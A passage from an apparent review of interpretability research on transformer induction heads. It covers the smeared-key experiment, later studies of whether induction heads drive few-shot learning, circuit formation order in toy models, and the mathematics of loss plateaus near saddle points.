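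For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relies partly on examples. In one, a 13-billion-parameter model was given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number encoded a combination of categories (month and fruit, or colour and fruit). When the model had to predict a number, one head directed about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination. The same head scored 0.94 for prefix matching on random tokens, so a head can evidently do both literal and abstract matching. But a few chosen examples don't show how much in-context learning such heads account for.

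Even small models don't follow the textbook mechanism exactly. In a comment published with the study, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described replacing the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with simple rules. Always attending to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of what the model lost when he ablated the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule based on single-token matches recovered about 65 per cent, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

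### The smeared-key experiment

A correlation in time can't show that induction heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make these heads easier to learn. In an ordinary one-layer model, the key at each position depends on the token there and not on the one before it. They gave every head one extra trainable number, α, which lets it blend each key with the preceding one:

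new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁, where s = σ(α)

The function σ turns α into a number between 0 and 1. The first token's key and all the queries and values are unchanged.

In the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. Suppose the query for B scores 5 against a key made from B and 0 against any other key. In an ordinary one-layer model (s = 1), the head attends to the two Bs, which doesn't help it predict C. With smeared keys, each B scores 5s and the C at position 3 scores 5(1 − s), because its key now includes some of the key for the B before it. Once training has pushed s below one half, C's position gets the most attention. The value there still comes from C, so a single head can copy C, which normally takes two heads in different layers.

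The one-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, and ordinary one-layer models trained in the same way did not. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models. An ordinary induction head gets little benefit from matching until an earlier head supplies information about preceding tokens in a subspace that it reads. With smeared keys that information is available from the start, and each head only has to learn how much of it to use. (The study presents smeared-key results for one and two layers only, which is why the grade for large models is weak.)

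The experiment tested what had held in-context learning back until the phase change, which ablating heads in a trained model can't show. The researchers removed one suspected obstacle before training began, and the improvement came sooner. They had predicted that if induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement would come early and the rest at the usual time. They judged that the results fitted the simpler account, in which induction heads are the main cause.

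The experiment also shows that the improvement does not require combining heads across layers, since a one-layer model with smeared keys improved despite having no earlier heads to combine with. This is some evidence against a rival explanation that Olsson and colleagues took seriously, in which the phase change is the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads are just one product of that ability. In an ordinary deep model, though, other combinations of heads may still form at the same time and contribute to the improvement.

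Smeared keys give a head information about neighbouring tokens, which could also help it with tasks other than induction. Olsson and colleagues therefore concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) describes a similar later design that let models learn induction heads much faster and with fewer layers.

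### Do induction heads account for most in-context learning?

The main objection to the larger hypothesis is that induction heads and in-context learning can appear together without the heads being responsible for most of the learning. The objection is especially strong here because Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts token 500 than token 50. Long texts repeat themselves, so a model that copies well will do better on this measure. But people also use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is Cairo, which the model can't copy from the prompt.

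Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the connection by training a model with about one billion parameters with much less incentive to copy. Whenever two adjacent tokens repeated a pair from earlier in the text, they left the second token out of the loss, which excluded 31.7 per cent of the training tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model repeated random sequences with 13.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for an ordinary model. A control model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random reached 93.5 per cent, so the drop did not come from having fewer tokens to learn from.

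The altered model showed no phase change, and its in-context learning score got worse during training. Yet it did about as well as the ordinary model on 34 few-shot tasks that called for new answers, averaging 19.5 per cent against 20.6. When the correct answer never appeared among the examples, the altered model did better, with 22.1 per cent against 15.1. On this stricter test, the two models acquired the ability at about the same point in training.

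Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score for the ordinary model, using only positions where copying would not give the right answer, and the sudden improvement disappeared. Olsson and colleagues' score mostly reflects the copying that induction heads do, so the match they found between the score and induction heads was partly a result of how they defined the score.

The altered model still developed some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so the experiment doesn't show that few-shot learning can do without them entirely. The main comparison also used a single seed. The training not only removed the reward for copying but also gave the model a reason to avoid it, because whenever a token recurred, only continuations that had not followed it before still counted. Avoiding copying would help on the stricter test, where repeating an earlier answer is always wrong, and may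 explain much of the altered model's lead. Even so, few-shot learning emerged on time in the altered model, which had no phase change.

Sabry and Belz (2025) tried the opposite intervention in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. They trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters on natural text mixed with short random-token sequences that each appeared twice in a row. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At the largest size, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple tasks such as capitalising a word. Removing the most active 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer hurt in-context learning more than removing random heads, and the relative drop was largest in models trained only on natural text. The repeated sequences seem to have spread copying over more heads without making the model depend on those heads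 more.

A model can copy well without many induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models did, but a test on 128-token sequences found only 4 induction heads in them, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. Training apparently builds fewer induction heads when another part of the model already does the copying.

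Ablations in larger models than Olsson and colleagues ablated support a modest version of their hypothesis. Sabry and Belz cite a 2025 study by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing a small fraction of induction heads cut the benefit of few-shot examples by up to about 32 per cent on abstract pattern tasks. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing only the top induction head from small open models clearly hurt performance on a copying task in some models, but had a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did as much harm or more. These results may understate the role of induction heads, because other heads can compensate for a missing one, but they fall well short of showing that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Later research has found that another type of head, the function vector head, matters more for few-shot tasks.

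### Attention to the first token comes later

A model's attention heads may not all take on their roles at once, although the name "phase change" can suggest that they do. Xu (2026) used checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* to compare how induction heads and heads that attend mainly to the first token emerge. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the correct earlier position at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions, and as a first-token head if it attended most strongly to the first token, by a factor of at least 30.

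The table shows how many billions of tokens each model had seen at the first checkpoint to reach each milestone.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 10 per cent first-token heads | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 30 per cent first-token heads | 80 | 264 | 104 |
| 50 per cent first-token heads | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| 70 per cent first-token heads | not reached | 264 | 1,677 |

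In OLMo 1B, it took 11 times as many training tokens for half of all heads to become first-token heads as it took for three induction heads to form. In OLMoE the ratio was 21, and it may be larger, because the induction heads were already present at the earliest public checkpoint. The ratio depends on the share of first-token heads used as the milestone. With a milestone of 10 per cent instead of half, OLMoE's ratio was only 2.

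The share of first-token heads also rose differently in the two models. In OLMo 1B, it jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between consecutive checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. In OLMoE, it climbed gradually, from 3.5 per cent at 20 billion tokens to 42 per cent at 104 billion and 76 per cent at the end. The first is a sharp transition and the second a ramp, according to Xu, who attributes the difference to architecture because both models reportedly learned from the same collection of web text. There was only one run of each model, so chance differences between runs could also have contributed.

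OLMo 1B's jump was not necessarily sudden, since it could have taken as long as 147 billion tokens, about half of Pythia's entire training run. Averaged over that interval, OLMo 1B gained about 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens, close to the 0.46 that OLMoE gained between 20 and 104 billion tokens. The clearer difference is that OLMoE's gains then slowed well short of 70 per cent, while OLMo 1B's did not.

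Attention therefore doesn't become organised all at once, at least in these two models. Most of their heads developed their most visible pattern, attention to the first token, long after the induction heads had formed. This doesn't contradict Olsson and colleagues, who tied the phase change to induction heads and never claimed that it included first-token attention. But a sudden change in attention patterns isn't necessarily the induction phase change, since it may come much later and involve different heads.

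For Pythia 1B, Xu could not tell which of the two processes started first, because both appeared between the checkpoints at 1 and 6 billion tokens. In a separate measurement at 2 billion tokens, at least one head already gave the induction target about 125 times as much attention as other positions. Xu did not count first-token heads at that checkpoint, but even at 6 billion tokens they made up only 11 per cent of all heads. Induction may therefore have come first in Pythia too.

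## In what order does gradient descent build an induction head?

The public checkpoints of language models are too far apart to show the order in which the parts of an induction circuit form, so researchers have studied small models that have little to learn besides induction. In most of them, the part of the circuit that writes to the output starts to form first, and attention to the right positions follows. The evidence comes from experiments in which a network starts with part of the circuit already in place, and from equations for how the weights grow.

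### Finishing part of the circuit in advance

Singh and colleagues ran such experiments on their two-layer network, which sees two labelled characters and must label a third. There are five possible labels, so guessing gives 20 per cent accuracy. In ordinary training the network reaches 50 per cent and stays there for a while, because it has learned to answer with one of the two labels in the prompt but not how to choose between them. The loss then falls to almost zero as induction heads form.

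To find out what the network still lacked on this plateau, Singh and colleagues grouped the five steps of the circuit into three subcircuits.

| Subcircuit | Steps |
|---|---|
| Layer 1 | attend to the previous token; copy it |
| Matching | read the query and key from the right subspaces; match them |
| Copying | read the value from the right subspace; copy it to the output |

They then trained the network several more times, each time clamping some of these steps so that they worked perfectly from the start while the network learned the rest. Only one second-layer head was active. To clamp matching, they set that head's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else. To clamp copying, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels in the prompt as the network's logits for those labels, and ruled out the other three. They fixed activations instead of weights because a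 first layer trained in another run may write to subspaces that the new second layer doesn't read.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| attention to the previous token | everything else | much the same |
| layer 1 | matching and copying | plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
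| copying | layer 1 and matching | short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| layer 1 and copying | matching | close to a smooth exponential fall |
| layer 1 and matching | copying | smooth exponential fall |

The toy loss ½(1 − abc)² helps to interpret these curves. If *b* and *c* are already 1, then under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) *a* changes at the rate 1 − a, and the loss falls exponentially with no plateau. If only *c* is 1, *a* and *b* must both be learned, and each one's gradient is scaled by the other. When both start small, both gradients are small, so the loss stays nearly flat before it drops. A curve without a plateau therefore suggests that only one component is still learning, while a plateau suggests that at least two are, and that each is slowing the other.

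By this test, the circuit has three interdependent parts. Earlier explanations usually focused on layer 1 and matching, on the assumption that copying was easy. Clamping attention to the previous token in one head changed little, so learning that attention was not the main obstacle. Clamping it in every first-layer head made learning much slower, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying.

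Singh and colleagues also tested saved checkpoints from an ordinary run, giving the second-layer head perfect attention at each one and measuring the loss. The resulting curve should track copying alone, but it still had a plateau and a sudden drop. In an ordinary run, copying gets little training until matching works, so its progress looks abrupt. Only the intervention during training showed that the model learns copying smoothly when matching is in place.

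Clamping can also identify which part causes a delay. Adding either classes of characters or labels delayed the drop in loss. With the other parts clamped, more classes slowed matching but not copying, and more labels slowed copying but not matching. The main clamping results held across five seeds, and the effects of classes and labels held across most of them.

These experiments show which parts delay one another. They don't directly show the order in which the parts form when nothing is clamped, but the plateau at 50 per cent is a clue. At that plateau the network answers with labels from the prompt, so it must already copy labels to the output to some extent, although it can't yet match.

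### Why the network builds several induction heads

The finished network has several induction heads whose contributions add up. To test whether it needs all of them to learn the task, Singh and colleagues trained the network eight times, each time with a different second-layer head as the only active one in that layer. The network learned the task almost perfectly every time, but later than it did with all eight heads active, so the extra heads speed up learning but aren't necessary for it.

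The head that learned fastest on its own was also the first to emerge in the full network, and it became the strongest. The other heads didn't emerge in order of how fast they learned on their own. The second to emerge was the third slowest on its own, so the strongest head may have changed what the others learned.

Later heads may correct the mistakes of earlier ones, but the evidence is mixed. On the sequences that the strongest head got wrong when it worked alone, another head scored 56 per cent, below its usual 65 per cent, so these sequences were probably harder in general. However, when Singh and colleagues gave each head perfect attention, the strongest head made most of its few copying mistakes on two labels, and two heads that had emerged later copied those labels almost without error.

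### From 28D² weights to three

Muşat and colleagues derived the order of formation mathematically, for a task much like this one. The input consists of N items, each followed by its label, and then one of the items again. The model has to output that item's label. With N = 3, the input might be a₁ b₁ a₂ b₂ a₃ b₃ a₂, and the answer is b₂. Items and labels are random vectors that change with every sequence, so the model can't memorise them. Each item also carries a random position vector, and its label carries the same vector with the two halves swapped, so the model can learn which item each label belongs to.

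The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. It has no MLPs, and each head copies the vectors it attends to. The loss is the squared distance between the output and the correct label.

The proof that training can move the weights in only 19 directions uses symmetry. If we rotate all the items and labels in the same way, every sequence remains as likely as before, so the average gradient can't change. Let G be a block of the gradient that connects items and labels with one another. Then

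E G Eᵀ = G for every rotation or reflection E

Only multiples of the identity matrix satisfy this. In two dimensions, let G have the rows (u, v) and (w, z). Reversing the sign of the first coordinate turns v and w into −v and −w, so both must be zero. Swapping the two coordinates exchanges u and z, so they must be equal. The same argument works in any number of dimensions, so a single number determines all D² weights in the block.

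Blocks that connect content with position must be zero, because we can reverse every position vector without changing the items or labels. Blocks that connect positions with positions keep two numbers each, because of the swapped halves. The first attention layer has 3 numbers, the second has 12 and the output layer has 4. Weights that start at zero fit this pattern, and each gradient step preserves it.

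In the experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, one in each layer:

- α, in the first attention layer, makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β, in the second attention layer, makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item.
- γ, in the output layer, passes on the label that the second layer retrieved.

Together they form an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues held the other 16 at zero, training took almost the same course and was slightly faster.

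### Why the output weight grows first

To work out the timing, Muşat and colleagues assume that the final item always repeats the one in the last pair. They also assume that all the vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Two quantities then describe all the attention that matters. The share of its attention that the last label gives to its item is

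p = e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2)

and the share that the final item gives to the correct label is

A = e^(βp) / (e^(βp) + 2N − 1)

All three numbers start at zero, so A is 1/2N and the second layer returns an even average with a faint trace of the right label. Outputting some of this average is better than outputting nothing, so γ receives a gradient immediately:

dγ/dt ≈ (1 − γ)/N

β receives a gradient only after γ has begun to grow, because attention can't affect the loss while the model ignores what it retrieves. Even then the gradient is weak. Raising β slightly increases A in proportion to A × p, and both of these shares are about 1/2N:

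dβ/dt ≈ γ/2N²

α has to wait for β as well, since it makes no difference which item a label has retrieved until the second layer uses that information:

dα/dt ≈ β × dβ/dt

The approximations hold for large N while α and β are small. Under them, γ takes time proportional to N to grow, and β takes time proportional to N². While β is below 1, α grows more slowly than β, and after that it grows faster. As α grows, p increases, which strengthens the gradients of both attention layers and speeds up learning. The first layer is therefore the last to form, but it forms quickly.

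Muşat and colleagues treat each number as having emerged once it reaches ½. They prove that γ emerges first, then β, then α, and that the total time grows as N². An approximate solution of the full equations gives the following times, in units where the learning rate is 1.

| Event | N = 100 | N = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| γ reaches ½ | 70 | 140 |
| β reaches ½ | 9,700 | 39,000 |
| α reaches ½ | 17,000 | 69,000 |
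| the loss falls sharply | 25,000 | 100,000 |

Doubling the number of pairs doubles the time for γ and roughly quadruples the other times. The table also shows that the circuit is still far from working when a parameter reaches ½. With N = 100 and α = ½, the last label gives its item only 0.8 per cent of its attention, compared with 0.5 per cent before training, and the model is still on its plateau.

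### Which assumptions did the experiments test?

The two theorems depend on different assumptions.

| Assumption | Theorem | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| all weights start at zero | both | kept in the timing test |
| each step uses the average gradient over all possible data | 19 directions | replaced by random batches; the weights still had the predicted form |
| the data have no preferred direction | 19 directions | kept |
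| steps are infinitely small | timing | replaced by ordinary steps |
| only α, β and γ can change | timing | kept in the timing test; training all the weights gave a similar course |
| the vectors are orthonormal | timing | kept in the timing test; dropped in other runs |
| the final item comes from the last pair | timing | kept in the timing test; dropped in other runs |
| no position can attend to itself | timing | no separate test |

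The timing test confirmed the growth with N², using a lower threshold of 0.1 for α and β to make the gap between them easier to see. But this is weaker support than it may seem. Every sequence has the same loss when the vectors are orthonormal and the final item comes from the last pair, so random batches add no noise and the test is close to solving the equations numerically.

Two of the untested assumptions make the circuit easier to find. If the final item came from an earlier pair, every later position would contain a trace of it after the first layer, and the second layer would have to distinguish the correct label from these positions. If positions could attend to themselves, as they can in ordinary transformers, the item's own position would at first contain slightly more of the item than its label does. In runs with random vectors and a randomly chosen item, the same three numbers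 still drove the fall in loss. The mechanism seems to work without these assumptions, but those runs did not test whether the time still grows as N².

Muşat and colleagues also trained a more ordinary two-layer transformer, with a vocabulary of 32 tokens and a standard residual stream. Its trained weights had the same simple structure, with one kind of connection dominating each layer. This supports their description of the circuit, but is not evidence for the order in which its parts formed.

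### When the output has nothing to learn early

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, had already found a similar order with a different loss. The network had two attention layers followed by an MLP that chose among 32 fixed labels, and each input contained eight labelled items. The network first learned to pick one of the eight labels in the input at random, raising accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. The attention patterns of both layers then appeared together, and accuracy suddenly jumped to near-perfect.

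To explain this, Reddy wrote a simplified loss with three numbers that play the same roles as α, β and γ. In simulations, the output number rose slowly, then both attention numbers grew rapidly. Reddy chose the form of this loss to capture the main features of the network, whereas Muşat and colleagues derived theirs from the weights of a specific model.

The two models also differ in why the output learns first. In Reddy's, the strength of the initial push on the output number is

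(L − N) / (L(2N + 1))

For L = 32 and N = 8, this is 0.044. It is zero when L = N, because every possible label then appears in the input, and picking one of them at random is no better than guessing among all labels. Reddy trained a reduced version of the network with L = N = 8 to test this case. Two of six seeds learned the task, and the other four converged to a worse solution. The full network also failed to learn reliably when L = N.

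The output is therefore learned first only if it can improve the predictions before attention works. In the task of Muşat and colleagues it always can, because the average always contains some of the right label. The network of Singh and colleagues can also benefit early, by narrowing five labels to two.

### Training the layers in a fixed order

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) used sequences closer to text. Most characters followed the letter-pair statistics of a Shakespeare text, which a model can store in its weights. The exceptions came after certain trigger characters. Each was always followed by the same character within a sequence, but that character changed between sequences, so the model needed induction to predict it. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, a two-layer transformer reached over 99 per cent accuracy on these characters after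 their first occurrence, while a one-layer model reached about 55 per cent. The two-layer model learned the general letter-pair statistics first and the induction head later.

To follow the circuit as it formed, Bietti and colleagues froze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values. They treated each remaining matrix as an associative memory, which stores links between input and output vectors:

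W = Σ cᵢⱼ vⱼ uᵢᵀ

If the vectors are nearly at right angles, multiplying W by uᵢ gives a sum of the vⱼ, each weighted by cᵢⱼ. In the simplest case, with one input token and one output token, a gradient step changes cᵢⱼ in proportion to how much more often j follows i in the data than the model predicts. An output matrix can learn in the same way from an unfocused average of the context, because the right character is present in that average more consistently than any other. Its link therefore strengthens, while the rest largely cancel out.

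When Bietti and colleagues trained the matrices together, the output links formed before the attention heads learned where to attend. They also proved that a few gradient steps are enough to build the circuit when taken from the top of the network down, first on the output matrix and then on the attention matrices. The proof fixes the order of the steps in advance, so only the training runs are evidence about which part forms first.

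The same caution applies to a result by Nichani and colleagues (2024), which Muşat and colleagues discuss. It shows that a two-layer transformer can learn to continue Markov chains (sequences in which each token depends on earlier ones) from examples in its context. Because the training proceeds in stages, the result shows that gradient descent can find the circuit under that schedule, but not in what order the layers would learn if they all trained at once. In the model of Muşat and colleagues, α, β and γ can all change from the beginning, and the equations determine their order.

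Imposed stages become more informative when researchers compare several orders. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, did this for a model with one attention layer and one output layer. The model had to decide whether a string contained a particular symbol, without being told which symbol to look for. Its prediction is

f = Σᵢ gᵢ wᵢ − 1

where gᵢ is the share of attention on symbol i and wᵢ is that symbol's output weight. By the rule for differentiating softmax, raising the attention score of symbol i changes the prediction at the rate

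gᵢ (wᵢ − w̄)

where w̄ is the average output weight, weighted by attention. If all the output weights are equal, this rate is zero for every symbol, and moving attention around has no effect. If the output weights are random, attention learns to favour symbols that happen to have useful weights, which need not include the target.

Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that taking one gradient step on the attention and then training only the output, for however long, fails for at least one target symbol. Taking one step on the output, then one on the attention, and then training the output further succeeds for every target. With 50 symbols and random starting weights, the output-first schedule reached 100 per cent accuracy and the attention-first schedule reached 76 per cent. On a simplified version of Bietti and colleagues' task, in which the first attention layer was already finished, the two schedules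 reached 100 and 26 per cent respectively.

The schedule in the proof is still artificial. For 50 symbols and a target loss of 0.1, its single attention step needs a step size above 16,000. But when Han and Ghoshdastidar also trained both layers together on six tasks, the output still generally moved first, though its lead was very brief on one task.

Training the output first gave no advantage on another of the tasks, in which a model with four attention heads had to detect whether a string contained both of two symbols. Training only the attention reached 94 per cent accuracy, training the output first reached 93, and training everything together reached 99. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several heads and random output weights, some heads may favour a target symbol from the start. Attention can then learn before the output is trained, so the order may matter less in wide networks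 such as language models.

### Why previous-token heads can still appear first

The results of Muşat and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Hoogland and colleagues. In Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, previous-token heads began to form before induction heads, but in Muşat and colleagues' equations the first layer forms last.

The studies conflict partly because the theorem is about weights, whereas researchers usually recognise heads by their attention patterns. In the equations for N = 100, when the last label gives half its attention to its item, the final item still gives only about 3 per cent to the correct label. By the time the final item gives half its attention to the correct label, the last label gives its item about 90 per cent. β starts to grow before α, but a researcher who looked only at attention patterns would conclude that the previous-token head formed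 first.

In a language model, attending to the previous token also helps predict common three-token sequences, because the model can then use the last two tokens. A first-layer previous-token head can therefore receive a useful gradient before any induction head exists. Attending to the previous token has no such benefit in the task of Muşat and colleagues. In a language model, then, the induction head may start forming when much of layer 1 is already in place. In the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, a network with a finished layer 1 still went through a plateau, because matching and copying still had to develop together.

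## Why does the loss stay flat and then fall?

Clamping experiments by Singh and colleagues suggest that a plateau appears when at least two parts of a circuit still have to develop and slow each other down. As the parts get stronger, they speed each other up, and the loss drops. The toy loss ½(1 − abc)² has three such parts. With only two, we can solve the equation exactly and calculate how long the plateau lasts.

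### A plateau with two weights

Suppose a network's prediction is the product of two weights, u and v, and the correct answer is 1:

L = ½ (1 − uv)²

Under gradient flow, each weight changes in proportion to the other:

du/dt = (1 − uv) v

dv/dt = (1 − uv) u

If the two start equal they stay equal, and their product s = uv obeys

ds/dt = 2s (1 − s)

While s is small, it grows exponentially, by a factor of about 7.4 per unit of time, and the growth stops as s approaches 1. Starting from s₀, s reaches one half after a time of ½ ln((1 − s₀)/s₀), which is about 2.3 for s₀ = 0.01 and 4.6 for s₀ = 0.0001. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 2.2 in both cases, so a smaller start lengthens the plateau but leaves the drop just as steep.

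| Time | Product s | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.002 |

In the first three time units, s grows almost 400-fold while the loss falls by only 8 per cent. The weights grow throughout, and the loss drops at time 4 because their product has become large enough to affect it noticeably, not because anything new happens then.

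Adding a third weight to the product makes the wait much longer. With the loss ½(1 − abc)² and three equal weights, each weight grows at the rate a²(1 − a³). This is about a² while a is small, so the wait is roughly 1/a₀, where a₀ is the starting value. If every weight starts at 0.1, a product of two weights reaches one half after 2.3 time units and a product of three after about 9. If every weight starts at 0.01, the times are 4.6 and 99. The product still takes only about 2 time units to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its final value.

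### From one saddle point to the next

The point u = v = 0 is a saddle point, where both gradients are zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Moving to u = v = 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.490, while moving to u = 0.1 and v = −0.1 raises it to 0.510. Near the saddle, the gradient is small and the equations reduce to du/dt ≈ v and dv/dt ≈ u, so the sum u + v grows exponentially and the difference u − v shrinks. Two weights with different small starting values therefore become nearly equal before they become large, and assuming they start equal introduces little error.

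A larger network can have many saddle points, and each may correspond to a solution of part of the task. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training slows down near one saddle, leaves in a direction that lowers the loss, and then approaches another, so the loss curve looks like a staircase.

The mathematics goes back to Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They studied deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them. The output of such a network is a linear function of its input, but its training is not linear, because the layers multiply one another. The exact solutions include long plateaus followed by rapid drops in the loss. *Neural networks* (2023), a book chapter that reviews the theory of deep learning, explains that these networks learn the correlations between inputs and outputs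 one mode at a time. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs and has a strength σ. In a two-layer network with suitable starting weights, each mode follows its own version of the toy equation:

ds/dt = 2s (σ − s)

Suppose three modes have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and each starts at s = 0.0001. They reach half their final size after 1.3, 2.5 and 4.6 time units, so the network learns the strongest correlation first. The chapter also describes a 2019 analysis that used this effect to model how children learn broad categories before finer ones.

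The staircase depends on the update rule as well as on the loss. The plateau would almost disappear if u and v moved at a constant speed of 1, however small their gradients were. Their product would then reach one half after about 0.6 time units from s₀ = 0.01 and 0.7 from s₀ = 0.0001. Muon, a recent optimiser, does something similar for whole matrices by giving all the main directions in an update about the same step size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares a simplified version of it with gradient flow. Under gradient flow, deep linear networks grow along one direction at a time, and networks with linear attention (attention without the softmax) grow one head at a time. Simplified Muon removes both effects. The paper suggests that transformers trained with Muon may not learn in stages either, but leaves this for further analysis.

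### Why a start at zero is not always a trap

If u and v both start at exactly zero, they never change. The three-parameter induction model of Muşat and colleagues also starts at zero, but it learns because softmax attention with zero weights attends equally to every available position, so the output weight receives a gradient at the first step. This is like starting one factor in the toy model slightly above zero. The loss then plateaus while the gradients on the attention weights are small but nonzero.

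### Partial solutions where the gradient nearly vanishes

A transformer on a plateau has often solved part of its task, unlike the toy model, which has learned nothing at that stage. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains why training can stall at such a partial solution. In the paper's task, the next token depends on the previous n − 1 tokens, and the probabilities change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to estimate them from the sequence itself. A partial solution uses fewer than n − 1 previous tokens. For example, the model might predict from how often each token has appeared so far, or from what followed earlier occurrences of the current token, as an induction head does.

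A model with a partial solution still makes errors, but their gradients can cancel out. Suppose X follows "A B" 90 per cent of the time and "C B" 10 per cent of the time, and the two pairs are equally common. A model that uses only the current token, B, gives X a 50 per cent probability, which is 40 points too low after "A B" and 40 points too high after "C B". If a weight affects both predictions equally, the two errors push it in opposite directions by the same amount, so its gradient is zero.

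To tell the cases apart, the model needs a first-layer head that retrieves the token two places back and a second-layer head that uses it for matching. In the partial solution that Varre and colleagues construct, both connections are zero. Each gets a gradient only when the other is nonzero, so neither gets one, just as with u and v.

Their theorem covers a simplified two-layer transformer without MLPs. Its first-layer attention depends only on position, part of its second layer is fixed, and each layer's output is concatenated with the earlier ones instead of added to them. For this model, they prove that the gradient at each partial solution tends to zero as the sequences and the attention weights grow without limit. They call these points near-stationary because the gradient reaches zero only in the limit.

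This result concerns the loss landscape. It does not establish whether training will reach a partial solution, how long it will stay there, or whether the point is a saddle. Varre and colleagues fill part of this gap with an experiment in which each token depended on the previous two. The loss still fell in steps, even though the sequences had only 32 tokens, far from the theorem's limit. At first, the two first-layer heads spread their attention evenly over earlier tokens. On a later plateau, both attended to the previous token, and the model made predictions from single-token matches. The loss fell again when one of the heads switched to the token two places back.

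### Attention patterns learned one at a time

Two heads had learned the same pattern before one of them switched to another. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied this behaviour in a transformer with one layer and three heads. Each token depended on the previous 12, which were divided into three blocks of four, and nearer blocks had more influence.

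After 60 training steps, all three heads attended mainly to the nearest block. By step 300, one had moved to the middle block, and by step 1,000 each head was attending mainly to a different block. To check that the predictions had changed in the same way, Yüksel and colleagues trained other transformers that had access to only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions came close to those of each restricted model in turn.

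All the heads begin with nearly uniform attention, so they receive nearly the same gradient, and the strongest correlation dominates it. If the heads are exactly identical, they stay that way and act as a single head. When Yüksel and colleagues started all the attention and value weights at zero, the model learned the first pattern and then stopped improving. Unlike at u = v = 0, the value weights did receive a gradient, through the uniform attention, but nothing made one head different from another.

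Softmax can also delay the next step. Raising the score of a position that already has attention A changes A at the rate A(1 − A), which is 0.25 when A is 0.5 but about 0.01 when A is 0.99. A head that has focused on one position is therefore slow to leave it. In the equations, the head that eventually moves starts by changing what it copies while it still attends to its old position. This adds an error to the output, and the other heads learn values that cancel it. The cancellation fades as the head's attention moves. Yüksel and colleagues found the same opposing values in a small trained transformer, which is good evidence that their equations describe more than the shape of the loss curve.

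The proofs are for a simpler regression problem under gradient flow, with exact average gradients, attention that depends only on position, and patterns that do not overlap. If all heads start identical and already lean towards the strongest pattern, they all converge to it. If they start only nearly identical, they stay close to that path for a limited time, which lasts longer the smaller their initial differences are. Another theorem shows that one head then learns the second pattern, assuming that the other heads adjust much faster and that this head has already begun to lower the loss. No single theorem covers a whole run from random initialization to the final solution.

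The number of plateaus can also differ from the number of patterns. When Yüksel and colleagues made the three blocks equally important, the model learned the three patterns in two stages, first one and then the other two together.

### Linearising around successive saddles

In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) also trained the token embeddings. They studied a one-layer, one-head transformer on sequences in which the next token either repeats the current one or is drawn at random, with one token much more common than the rest. They replaced the training equations with linear ones near each point where the gradient is zero, as we did above for u and v. In this approximation, a run that starts a distance ε from a saddle takes time proportional to ln(1/ε) to leave it.

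The point where all weights are zero is a saddle in this model, unlike in the induction model. If the embeddings are zero, attention can only average zeros, so the output matrix gets no gradient. From small random starting weights, the embeddings and the output matrix grow together while the attention weights hardly change. Training then approaches a second saddle, where the model predicts each token according to its overall frequency, whatever the input. Near this saddle, the query and key matrices follow equations of the same form as du/dt ≈ v and dv/dt ≈ u, so they grow exponentially, and all tokens begin to attend to the most common one.

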